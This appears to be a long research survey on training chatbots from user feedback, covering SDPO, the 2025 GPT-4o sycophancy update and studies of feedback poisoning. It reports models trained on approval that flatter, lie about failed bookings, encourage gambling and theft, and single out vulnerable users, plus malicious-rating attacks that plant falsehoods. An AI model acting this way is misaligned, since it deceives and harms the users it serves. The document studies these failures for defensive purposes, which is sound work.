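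It is hard to decide which rules to trust. A rule that the model would never have predicted may reflect information it lacks or a mistake by the user, and the model can't distinguish the two. Wang and colleagues call this the "Signal-or-Noise Dilemma". Their system, UNO, has the model predict the rules from the question alone and measures how far the predictions are from the real rules. If the gap is small for a group of similar chats, UNO trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on the pairs. If the gap is large, UNO trains a critic that predicts what users would object to, and the chatbot uses the critic's output to revise its draft.

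On MemoryBench, a test with simulated users, UNO raised Qwen3-8B's score on short questions with long answers from 74.4 to 77.1. Ordinary fine-tuning or DPO on the same pairs lowered it to about 70. With the critic, answers take 1.5 to 1.8 times as long on average. The gap is also an unreliable measure of truth, because a misconception that users and the model share would look safe to learn from.

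### Scoring each word in hindsight

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method that needs no labels, rewrites or rules. It builds on the observation that a chatbot can often fix its reply after the user complains. SDPO uses the model's behaviour after seeing the complaint to train the same model to behave that way without it.

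Each training example consists of the chat so far, the reply and the user's next message. The software runs the existing reply through the model twice and generates nothing new. In the first pass, the model has only the chat before the reply. In the second, its prompt also contains the user's next message, introduced as a future message that should guide the answer. Each pass gives every word of the reply a probability, given the words before it. (Strictly, this happens token by token.) The word's advantage is the logarithm of the ratio:

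A = log [p(word given chat and follow-up) / p(word given chat)]

Suppose the chatbot had written that the two drugs are "fine" together and had suggested that the woman ask her "pharmacist". In this example, with invented numbers, adding her correction to the model's context lowers the probability of "fine" from 0.60 to 0.15, so its advantage is log 0.25, or about −1.39. The probability of "pharmacist" rises from 0.50 to 0.90, for an advantage of about +0.59. Training then makes "fine" less likely in this context and "pharmacist" more likely, with more than twice the weight on the first change. A thumbs-down would have penalized both words. One possible weakness is that "pharmacist" may become more likely simply because the woman used the word.

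Over many examples, the model moves towards the answers it would give with the user's reaction already in its input. On average, this is the same as reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the model's ordinary predictions and its hindsight predictions, which are held fixed as the target during each update. If the next message has nothing to do with the reply, including it barely changes the probabilities, so the model learns little. In one of the team's examples, a user asks for an email to a colleague and then for the answer to 27 × 4, and the advantages are close to zero throughout the email.

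For the main experiment, the team used the roughly 20,000 WildChat conversations that Shi and colleagues had selected. They removed about 6,000 that had no follow-up, which left 14,000 conversations with about 50,000 interactions. They trained four models with 4 to 8 billion weights: two sizes of Qwen3 and two versions of Olmo 3, one from before preference training and one from after. The table shows scores in percent before and after SDPO. The last row comes from a separate run on 14,000 WildChat conversations picked at random.

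| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Following instructions (IFEval) | Maths and coding (Arena-Hard) | Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
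| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, random chats | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 13.7 → 14.0 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

Most of the changes are gains, but many of the gains are small, as are the losses. IFEval has 541 prompts, so the second Olmo model's improvement of 0.2 points amounts to a single prompt. The only large gain is Qwen3-4B's 8.2 points on AlpacaEval. Kleine Buening and colleagues chose the learning rate by trying several values on that model and then used the same value for the others, which may have favored Qwen3-4B.

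When the team fine-tuned Qwen3-4B directly on the logged replies, many of which were poor, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9% to 18.9%, so the gains did not come from imitating those replies. Unlike this kind of fine-tuning, which can only pull a model towards the replies it is trained on, SDPO can push a model away from a bad reply.

SDPO can also adapt a model to one person. After only 50 interactions with a simulated user who wanted short, casual and simple answers, the trained Qwen3-4B beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons. When the user's preferences reversed, the model adapted to the new ones. Another language model both simulated the user and judged the answers, so the feedback was more consistent than a real person's would be.

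Kleine Buening and colleagues also give a proposition that links SDPO to the user's hidden reward, r, meaning how much the user truly values a reply. It rests on strong assumptions about the user and the model:

- The user picks the next message o with a probability proportional to p(o given chat) × exp(r), where r here is the reward of that message after that reply. Messages with a higher reward are exponentially more likely. The value of a reply is the average of this reward over the messages that might follow it.
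- The model updates its predictions by Bayes' rule. Its hindsight probability for a reply is proportional to the original probability times the chance that such a reply would lead to that message.

Under these assumptions, the advantage of a whole reply, averaged over possible messages, equals r − log Z. Z, which keeps the probabilities adding up to 1, depends on the reply. If one reply makes every possible next message more rewarding by the same amount, r and log Z rise equally and the advantage stays the same. So even in the ideal case, maximising the advantage is not quite the same as maximising the reward. The team calls the assumptions "clearly idealized" and offers the result as an interpretation. It provides no guarantee for real users, whose hidden reward may be higher for a false or harmful answer.

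### Why another team found less

Liu and colleagues tested directly whether the content of a complaint helps. From each data source, they took 20,000 conversations in which a user had reacted negatively. GPT-4o-mini then wrote two replacements for each criticised reply, one using only the user's request and the other also using the old reply and the complaint. They fine-tuned two older models with 7 billion weights, Vicuna and Mistral, on each set of replacements. They tested the resulting models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by people, and on 500 longer, more complex requests from real users in WildBench.

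| Source of chats and model | MT-Bench, without → with complaint | WildBench, without → with complaint |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped on the short questions in three of four cases and hurt on the complex ones in all four. Complaints were also an unreliable guide to which conversations were most worth learning from. On WildBench, models trained on new replies to randomly chosen requests did better than those trained on new replies to requests that had led to complaints. Training with KTO on approval and disapproval alone gave mixed results.

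Liu and colleagues' results conflict with the SDPO results partly because the two studies made different comparisons. Kleine Buening and colleagues compared each model with its untrained version, while Liu and colleagues compared two kinds of training. On both benchmarks, Liu and colleagues also tested four models trained with complaints against their untrained versions, and the trained models won six of the eight comparisons. The exceptions were the two Vicuna models on WildBench. It is unknown whether SDPO would beat training on the same chats without the follow-ups, because its main experiment has no such control.

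The complaint may also result from a poor prompt. Suppose someone asks for a plot and then asks for a label on the y-axis. A rewritten answer that includes the label fits the user's wishes but goes beyond the original request. A model trained on many such rewrites learns to add things nobody asked for, and Liu and colleagues suggest that this hurts on WildBench, where users spell out what they want. The prompts that led to complaints were slightly worse than average in LMSYS-Chat-1M but not in WildChat. Since the harm on WildBench was just as clear with WildChat, poor prompts can only be part of the explanation.

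Detecting feedback automatically is also error-prone. Liu and colleagues tested their detector on full conversations that they had labelled by hand. Of the messages it flagged, 61% were feedback, and it found only 36% of all the feedback. Praise can mislead too. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, some users praised a model for going along with a harmful request, to encourage it to continue.

Finally, the replies in the logs came from models other than the ones being trained. More than half of the LMSYS conversations used Vicuna-13B, an early open model, and the WildChat replies came from 2023 versions of GPT. A complaint about Vicuna's mistake adds little if GPT-4o-mini would never have made it. SDPO's theory assumes that the model in training wrote the reply, but here GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written it. A complaint about GPT-3.5's long-windedness may not apply to Qwen3. Companies that train on their own chatbots'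 recent conversations can largely avoid this problem, so the public experiments may understate what those companies could achieve.

### Which complaints deserve to change the model?

An independent test of SDPO gave less encouraging results than the original. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, tested it on MemoryBench. SDPO raised the average score of Qwen3-8B by 0.4 points, about the size of the variation between repeated runs, and lowered that of the 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3 by 1.1 points.

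Li and colleagues blame the habit of treating each message as a single lesson. In one message, a user might correct a fact, ask for an analogy from the kitchen and request an unrelated poem. The correction applies to any good answer to the question. The analogy suits this user but would be odd as a default. The poem has no bearing on the earlier reply. Their method has the model split each message into these parts. It applies a form of SDPO only to the corrections and trains a second adapter to decide when an optional refinement is worth adding. With the corrections alone, average scores rose by 2.7 points for Qwen3-8B and 1.6 for Ministral 3. With the refinements, they rose by 6.7 and 3.4.

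MemoryBench's simulated users make learning from users' replies look easier than it is. Li and colleagues had another model check whether feedback was relevant, diagnostic, specific and actionable. The feedback met all four conditions in 97.0% of the simulated tasks but only 50.4% of tasks from real WildChat users. Qwen3-8B classed about 19% of the parts of the real chats as corrections, 43% as refinements and 38% as nothing to learn from. Training on real chats still helped, but less. Ministral 3 gained about 2.5 points on AlpacaEval and 3.8 on IFEval, while its score on MMLU-Pro, the knowledge test, hardly changed.

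Mistakes in interpreting users' reactions can also build up when a model is trained on them continually. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, had very small models work for simulated users by day and fine-tuned them each night on the attempts that seemed to have succeeded. A separate model judged success from the user's reaction. In simulated online shopping, one version of this judge mistook polite thanks for approval, and three of five models collapsed after the first night's training. An improved version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. With this judge, four of five models performed nearly as well for two weeks as models trained on the true outcomes, but by day 60 they had declined to the level of models that judged their own work. Across 97 two-week runs, the share of failed attempts among the training examples had a correlation of −0.81 with the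 model's final performance.

Reading reactions more accurately can't solve the whole problem. In a second setting, simulated customers dealt with a service agent and couldn't see whether it had carried out their request. The judge read their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the lessons were failures that the customers had thanked the agent for. Models this small may be unusually fragile, but Kongsilp's point that "a reaction carries no information the user did not have" applies to a model of any size. If the woman had never spoken to her pharmacist, she might have thanked the chatbot for telling her that ibuprofen was fine, and WildReward would then have put that reply in its highest class.

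## Why can training on approval make a model flatter or deceive?

Users may approve of a wrong reply because they don't know it's wrong or because they like what it tells them. Someone who hopes to hear that their business plan is brilliant may give a thumbs-up to any reply that calls it brilliant. Sycophancy is researchers' term for telling users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth or the users' interests. It includes agreeing with a false claim and praising a bad decision when no fact is in dispute.

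### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users. When one person wrote that they had given up their medication for a spiritual journey, the chatbot replied that it was proud of them, according to Ynetnews' *'We messed up'*.

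The fullest account of the training is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). OpenAI combines several reward signals, including ones for whether replies are correct, helpful, safe and liked. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI wrote that ratings can favour agreeable replies, and that the update as a whole weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It did not explain what the primary signal measured.

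OpenAI blamed the ratings only in part. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. The system prompt, the standing instructions that the company adds to every chat, may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported a well-known hacker's claim that it included an instruction to match the user's "vibe". OpenAI reduced much of the problem by editing the prompt before it replaced the model, but this doesn't prove that the old prompt was the cause, because a new prompt can also reduce behavior that came from training.

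Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, put more of the blame on the ratings. They interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees and reported that the company had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI published no comparison of the update with and without the ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

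Before its release, the update scored well on OpenAI's fixed test sets, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison liked it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were more likely to come back every day. But the live comparison relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and on users' preferences, and the update had trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to flatter would therefore pass such a test more easily.

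None of the release tests measured sycophancy, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the model was too eager to validate users and prolong conversations. OpenAI released it anyway because users had liked it, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The restored version, from March, was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. The new reward signal therefore probably made an existing problem worse.

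OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behavioural faults, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even if users liked the model. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, consider a trial phase for volunteers, and announce even subtle updates.

### A small weight can decide the outcome

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to endorse a dangerous plan. The chatbot can refuse properly or warmly encourage the plan. The scores below are invented.

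| | Helpfulness | Safety | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper refusal | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Warm but unsafe reply | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Helpfulness has a weight of 0.7, safety 0.3 and approval w. The total rewards are:

- proper refusal: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.1w = 0.72 + 0.1w
- unsafe reply: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.9w = 0.63 + 0.9w

The unsafe reply scores higher than the refusal when 0.8w exceeds 0.09, or when w is above about 0.11. At w = 0.1, the refusal leads by 0.01. At w = 0.3, the unsafe reply leads by 0.15, even though safety and approval have equal weight, because the two replies differ far more in approval than in safety.

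Weakening another signal has the same effect as strengthening approval. If w stays at 0.1 and the weight on safety falls from 0.3 to 0.26, the unsafe reply scores higher. Several changes that each look harmless could combine in this way to produce a sycophantic model, as OpenAI believes happened.

A higher reward makes a reply more likely without making it certain. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed how far training shifts the odds. In the ideal case, training with a penalty for drifting from the starting model gives:

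new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

Here r is the reward, and β is the strength of the training (β has a different role in KTO). Suppose the starting model gives the unsafe reply 5% of the time and refuses otherwise. With w = 0.3, training raises the unsafe rate to 19% at β = 10 and to 83% at β = 30. With w = 0.1, training at β = 30 lowers it to just under 4%.

Shapira and colleagues then applied the formula to cases where users state a false belief. Under gentle training, sycophancy increases if replies that agree with the belief get more reward on average than replies that correct it. Under strong training, a few agreeing replies with exceptionally high scores can be enough to increase it. If the starting model almost never agrees with such a belief, gentle training has little sycophancy to amplify.

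Researchers tested how often rewards favour agreement by adding a user's wrong belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers had a model write several replies and kept the one with the highest score, generating more candidates increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest. Training with a reward model can therefore encourage honesty on most questions but flattery on a large minority. These reward models were not trained on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the share for real user ratings could be higher or lower.

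Shapira and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that it would be higher. A contractor who rates a reply to somebody else's question may not share that person's mistake. But if the woman who asked about ibuprofen had already believed the combination was safe, she would have judged the answer by the same false belief.

### Training on users who reward harm

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports behaviour much worse than flattery. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play its users and rate its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, they labelled the best-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, then trained the model on both groups with KTO. They used the new model for the next round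 and continued until ratings stopped rising.

| Setting | What raised the ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chats | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling | To encourage the wish and omit its consequences |
| Booking a ticket or table | Not hearing about an error | To claim that a failed booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after taking the risk | To play down the dangers, so that more users took the risk |
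| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had almost always behaved properly outside the advice setting. In one therapy-style chat, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medicine from work. The trained model called this "a temporary loan" and advised her to track the stock so that nobody would notice. Approval can also produce deception, as in the booking setting, where a lie earned a better rating than the truth because the user couldn't see the error message.

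In these first experiments, every user rewarded harm. The team then changed the therapy-style chats so that only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging their harmful wishes, while the rest rewarded good advice. The model learned to behave badly with the 2% and properly with nearly everyone else. Notes about each user, similar to those in a chatbot's memory, helped it tell them apart. Some notes described the vulnerable users as gullible, but when half of the users were vulnerable and the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, the model learned to identify the vulnerable users by colour.

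In another version, both groups sent identical opening messages, so the model could only tell them apart from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others.

The team's selection method may help explain why 2% of users was enough. The team used only the best-rated sixteenth of conversations, about 6%, as positive examples. If vulnerable users gave the highest ratings and the team ranked all conversations together, this 2% of users could supply almost a third of those examples. By oversampling hearts, Meta likewise gave extra influence to the few people who leave them.

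Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to mix ordinary safety data into each round of training, but the harmful behaviour in therapy-style chats hardly declined, even when this data made up as much as 75% of the total. The other was to have GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it considered harmful, which helped in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about failed bookings but more often discouraged users from booking at all, which a reviewer is less likely to notice than a plain lie. For instance, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

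Standard tests mostly failed to detect the harmful behaviour. Training on simulated users often left scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity unchanged, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores no longer differed from the original model's. Adding safety data improved the scores without fixing the behaviour. General test questions would rarely include the cues that set off the harmful replies.

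These results show that the behaviour can arise but provide little evidence of how often it would. The team instructed the simulated users to reward harm, the booking tool always failed, and users who took a risky choice always enjoyed the result. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of this are unrealistic. Real people who take up gambling on a chatbot's advice may come back angry. The main model was also small and dates from 2024. The team found the same pattern in three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion weights, but all of these are far less capable than the models that companies now deploy.

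No one appears to have independently replicated the findings of Williams and colleagues. The closest evidence from real people is a 2024 study they cite, in which Wen and colleagues found that training on human ratings can teach a model to convince paid annotators that wrong answers to factual and coding questions are right. Kongsilp's simulated customers similarly thanked a service agent for requests it had not carried out. The GPT-4o update confirmed that flattery can reach a real product, but there is no comparable public evidence of a deployed chatbot that learned from ratings to pick out vulnerable users.

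### Users who give bad feedback on purpose

Unlike the sincere users discussed so far, some people may rate falsehoods highly because they want the model to repeat them. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether someone with an ordinary account could get a model to repeat falsehoods this way, given that they can choose the prompts and ratings but can't write the chatbot's replies. Meta had already encountered hostile users of its chatbot BlenderBot 3.

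The team trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 2,000 rated replies, of which 10% came from the simulated attacker. In one experiment, the attacker promoted a false claim about an imaginary animal. Before training, the model chose the false claim in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards, it did so in 51% or 65%, depending on the attacker's prompts. Its general knowledge scores barely changed, so a company that checked only those scores would have missed the problem.

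Ordinary feedback did little to dilute the attack. For a piece of false financial news, 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones led the model to choose the falsehood 73% of the time, compared with 34% before training. The number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the malicious ratings all push the model in the same direction, while most ordinary ratings concern other subjects and don't counteract them. If that holds for larger systems, a company can't rely on its many honest users to protect the model.

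The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. For the imaginary animal and the false news, it usually fell back on what it had learned before the attack. Even when the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 ratings, false content appeared in only 16% of answers. Insecure programming was an exception, with the promoted flaw appearing in 60% of the model's solutions. The model could already write such code, so the attack only had to make it more likely to do so. With DPO instead of KTO, the effect on multiple-choice questions was only about 11%, although Hillel and colleagues call it comparable.

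The experiments omitted the defences a company could use, such as limiting each account's influence, searching for suspiciously similar prompts, or fact-checking highly rated replies. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, it capped the number of prompts it used from each customer, mainly to keep the data varied. A cap on ratings would at least force an attacker to use many accounts.

### How well do the remedies work?

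A company can cap the weight given to approval. In the invented example, the refusal would win under any cap below 0.11. But a cap works best against the harms that are easiest to recognise, because a safety reward penalises mild flattery much less than open encouragement of danger. If the warm reply scored 0.9 for safety, it would win at any weight above about 0.04, and if both replies scored 1.0, it would win at any weight.

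Meta's results also suggest that giving hearts a low weight isn't enough, because safety violations were about as common with a weight of 0.1 as with 0.3.

**Separate safety rewards.** If a safety score is simply added to the total, enough approval can outweigh it. A stricter rule would count approval only if a reply passes a safety threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the unsafe reply in the example would lose its approval score and could not win. Han and colleagues' proposal to count hearts only when helpfulness is high would not help here, because both replies are equally helpful. A threshold is also only as reliable as the model that checks it, as the filtered booking chats showed.

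Shapira and colleagues proposed a penalty for agreeing with a false belief, just large enough to keep training from increasing such agreement. If the unsafe reply in the example counted as such agreement, the penalty at w = 0.3 would be 0.15, equal to its lead. They proved that this penalty changes the trained model as little as possible, but did not test it in training. It also requires software that can recognise both a false belief and subtle agreement with it.

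OpenAI took a related approach with GPT-5, released in August 2025. It scored replies in realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of prompts, the sycophancy score was 0.145 for GPT-4o, 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early tests on live traffic, OpenAI found that the fast model gave sycophantic replies 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

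This is the best evidence that a company can reduce sycophancy in a real product through training. The live results matter most, because a model trained to lower a score can be expected to do well on a similar test. Still, OpenAI reported only the relative decline, and GPT-4o had a known sycophancy problem. The reduction also had a drawback. Some users found GPT-5 cold, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with people. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

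In its first statement on the GPT-4o update, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This could help with advice that pleases users at first and disappoints them later, but it would be less useful against flattery they keep enjoying. The April version had, after all, done well at getting users to come back daily.

*AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on AI flattery, describes a Stanford experiment that supports the same conclusion. The experiment had 2,405 participants and was published in *Science* in March 2026. Those who talked to a sycophantic AI about a conflict became more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted the AI more and were more inclined to use it again. A company that measured only satisfaction or return visits would count these conversations as successes.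 It would also need to measure outcomes outside the chat, such as whether the user made up with a friend, which are much harder to observe.

Williams and colleagues also expect that better methods for training on long conversations would make manipulation more effective, since a model could influence users now to earn approval later. Their trials with up to ten steps did not show this, but the training was unstable.

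A test that measured sycophancy could have blocked the release of the GPT-4o update. Anthropic tests for it by having one Claude model play a user through dozens of exchanges with the model being tested, while another grades that model's replies. In results published after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the three Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging delusions.

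Results were weaker in a second test, in which Anthropic had the models continue older real conversations where an earlier Claude might have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic had not selected conversations that had clearly gone wrong, so the models may not have needed to correct course in every case. It attributes Haiku's higher rate to training that emphasised pushback, which testers sometimes found excessive, and sees a trade-off between pushback and warmth.

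The same trade-off appeared in June 2026, when Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" on sycophancy compared with Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A release test therefore has to check for both faults, or developers can pass it by making the model disagreeable.

According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI now uses tests that can block even internal use of a model. It introduced them as part of its safeguards for a model with dangerous hacking abilities, so they are separate from the check on flattery it promised in 2025. The card also reports that Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on tests of emotional reliance among users under 18.

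Studies from outside the companies are less encouraging. In the Stanford work that Lee describes, 11 models responded to about 2,000 stories from an online forum where most commenters had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They sided with the writer 51% of the time. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news article by Губайловский, reports on another Stanford study, which tracked known weaknesses of language models over several years. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but three had grown, including the tendency to agree with users.

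These findings can be compatible with the companies' figures. OpenAI and Anthropic each used tests they had designed themselves to compare a new model with one of their older ones, while the Stanford researchers looked across many models. The tests also measure different things. A model may learn to correct a false statement about ibuprofen and still side with a user who has treated a friend badly, because no fact in the conversation shows that the user is wrong.

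## Do user conversations help make models safer?

Training on user approval can make a chatbot less safe, but companies also use conversations to try to make it safer. They search them for failures that test writers did not imagine, train classifiers on them to detect abuse, and train the chatbot on them to reply better. The evidence differs greatly between these uses, so a company's general claim that user data "improves safety" means little unless it specifies how.

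### BlenderBot 3 and the trolls

In August 2022, Meta put BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion weights, on a public website for adults in the United States. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a plan to retrain the chatbot in large batches on what visitors said to it. Visitors agreed to let Meta release their chats for research but could withhold individual conversations. They could also rate any reply and, after a thumbs-down, say what was wrong with it.

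*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. It classed about a quarter as adversarial because Meta's safety filter had flagged more than 5% of the messages in each. In these conversations, paid crowdworkers judged 23% of the users' messages inappropriate, compared with 2.4% of the chatbot's. Users' complaints were also unreliable, as crowdworkers considered 46% of the replies that users had marked as inappropriate to be good.

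People who sabotage feedback tend to do so repeatedly, which makes them easier to catch. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, split the data into parts, trained a classifier on all but one part, and used it to predict the labels in the remaining part. They repeated this until every label had a prediction. They then discarded everything from users whose labels disagreed with the predictions too often, and only the disagreeing labels from everyone else.

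The tests used small artificial datasets in which half of the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. A classifier trained on all the data misjudged 31% of new messages. Removing suspicious labels without looking at who gave them reduced this error rate to 19%, and the method that also judged users reduced it to 12%. With perfect knowledge of which labels were false, the error rate would have been 8%.

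The filtering method raised the error rate from 21% to 28% when trolls wrote nothing but subtly offensive messages and marked them all as safe, perhaps because no honest user had labelled similar messages correctly. The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* promoted falsehoods that ordinary users never discussed, so filtering might miss this attack for the same reason.

Discarding unreliable users from BlenderBot's real feedback only slightly raised the accuracy of a reward model trained on users' ratings, from 80.7% to 82.0%. A reward model trained on crowdworkers' ratings reached 88.8% with about a quarter as many examples, although the test favoured it because crowdworkers had also supplied the test's correct answers.

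Xu and colleagues used both kinds of ratings to train BlenderBot 3x. Crowdworkers rated 94.4% of its replies good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3, and the share of inappropriate replies fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. But the team had selected harmless conversations for this comparison.

They tested how a smaller version, with 3 billion weights, behaved when provoked. Training it on the reward model's thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels improved its replies in general but did not make them safer. In the most hostile chats, the share of safe replies fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. With a different method, the team found moments where the chatbot had said something unsafe and trained it to call the topic sensitive and suggest another. They also trained it not to give that answer in harmless chats. The share of safe replies rose to 99.6%.

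This method took the difficult situations from users' conversations and the right answer from engineers. The result probably looks better than it is, because the same classifier identified the unsafe replies and evaluated the new ones.

### Psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company used real conversations, tests and user research to learn where such risks arise. It then wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, had outside experts review them, and trained the model further. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners took part, some by writing ideal replies and some by rating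 the model's. OpenAI does not specify whether the training examples included users' chats.

OpenAI measured the result in three ways. An automated grader scored more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. Clinicians judged about 1,800 replies in total. OpenAI also estimated how often replies in real traffic fell short of its guides.

| | Acceptable replies on the hard set, August → October | Undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Replies in real traffic that fell short |
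|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania, delusions | 27% → 92% | −39% | −65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% → 91% | −52% | −65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 97% | −42% | about −80% |

The striking jump from 27% to 92% is less informative than some of the other figures. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built its hard sets around cases that existing models handled badly. This selection partly accounts for the August model's low score, and a new model that failed just as often, but in different conversations, would also have scored higher. The automated grader also applied the same guides that OpenAI used in training.

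The clinicians' ratings are more independent, though the clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o. They agreed with one another in 71–77% of cases, which is modest when the only choices are desirable and undesirable. The figures for real traffic matter most, but OpenAI also added crisis hotlines and sent sensitive conversations to safer models, and it attributes the decline for self-harm to these safeguards as well as the new model. None of these results shows how much user conversations contributed.

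### Why a hard test exaggerates

A hard set contains only conversations about the risk in question, mostly ones likely to go wrong. Such conversations are rare in ordinary traffic. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages showed signs of suicidal thoughts and 0.01% showed signs of psychosis or mania.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published both kinds of figure for OpenAI's reasoning models. These are the results for self-harm:

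| Model | Unsafe replies on the hard set | Unsafe replies per 100,000 in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.1% | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.2% | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | 3.7 |

GPT-5.4's failure rate on the hard set is about 350 times its rate in ordinary use. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, failures fell by more than four-fifths on the hard set but only by a third in ordinary use. The two rates can even move in opposite directions. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the failure rate for sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9% on the hard set but rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies in ordinary use.

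Neither column shows how likely a person in crisis is to receive an unsafe reply. If about 50 messages in 100,000 show suicidal thoughts and 3.7 replies in 100,000 are unsafe, the chance would be around 7%. This figure is very rough because the two estimates come from different models, months and definitions, and the grader may have wrongly marked some replies as unsafe.

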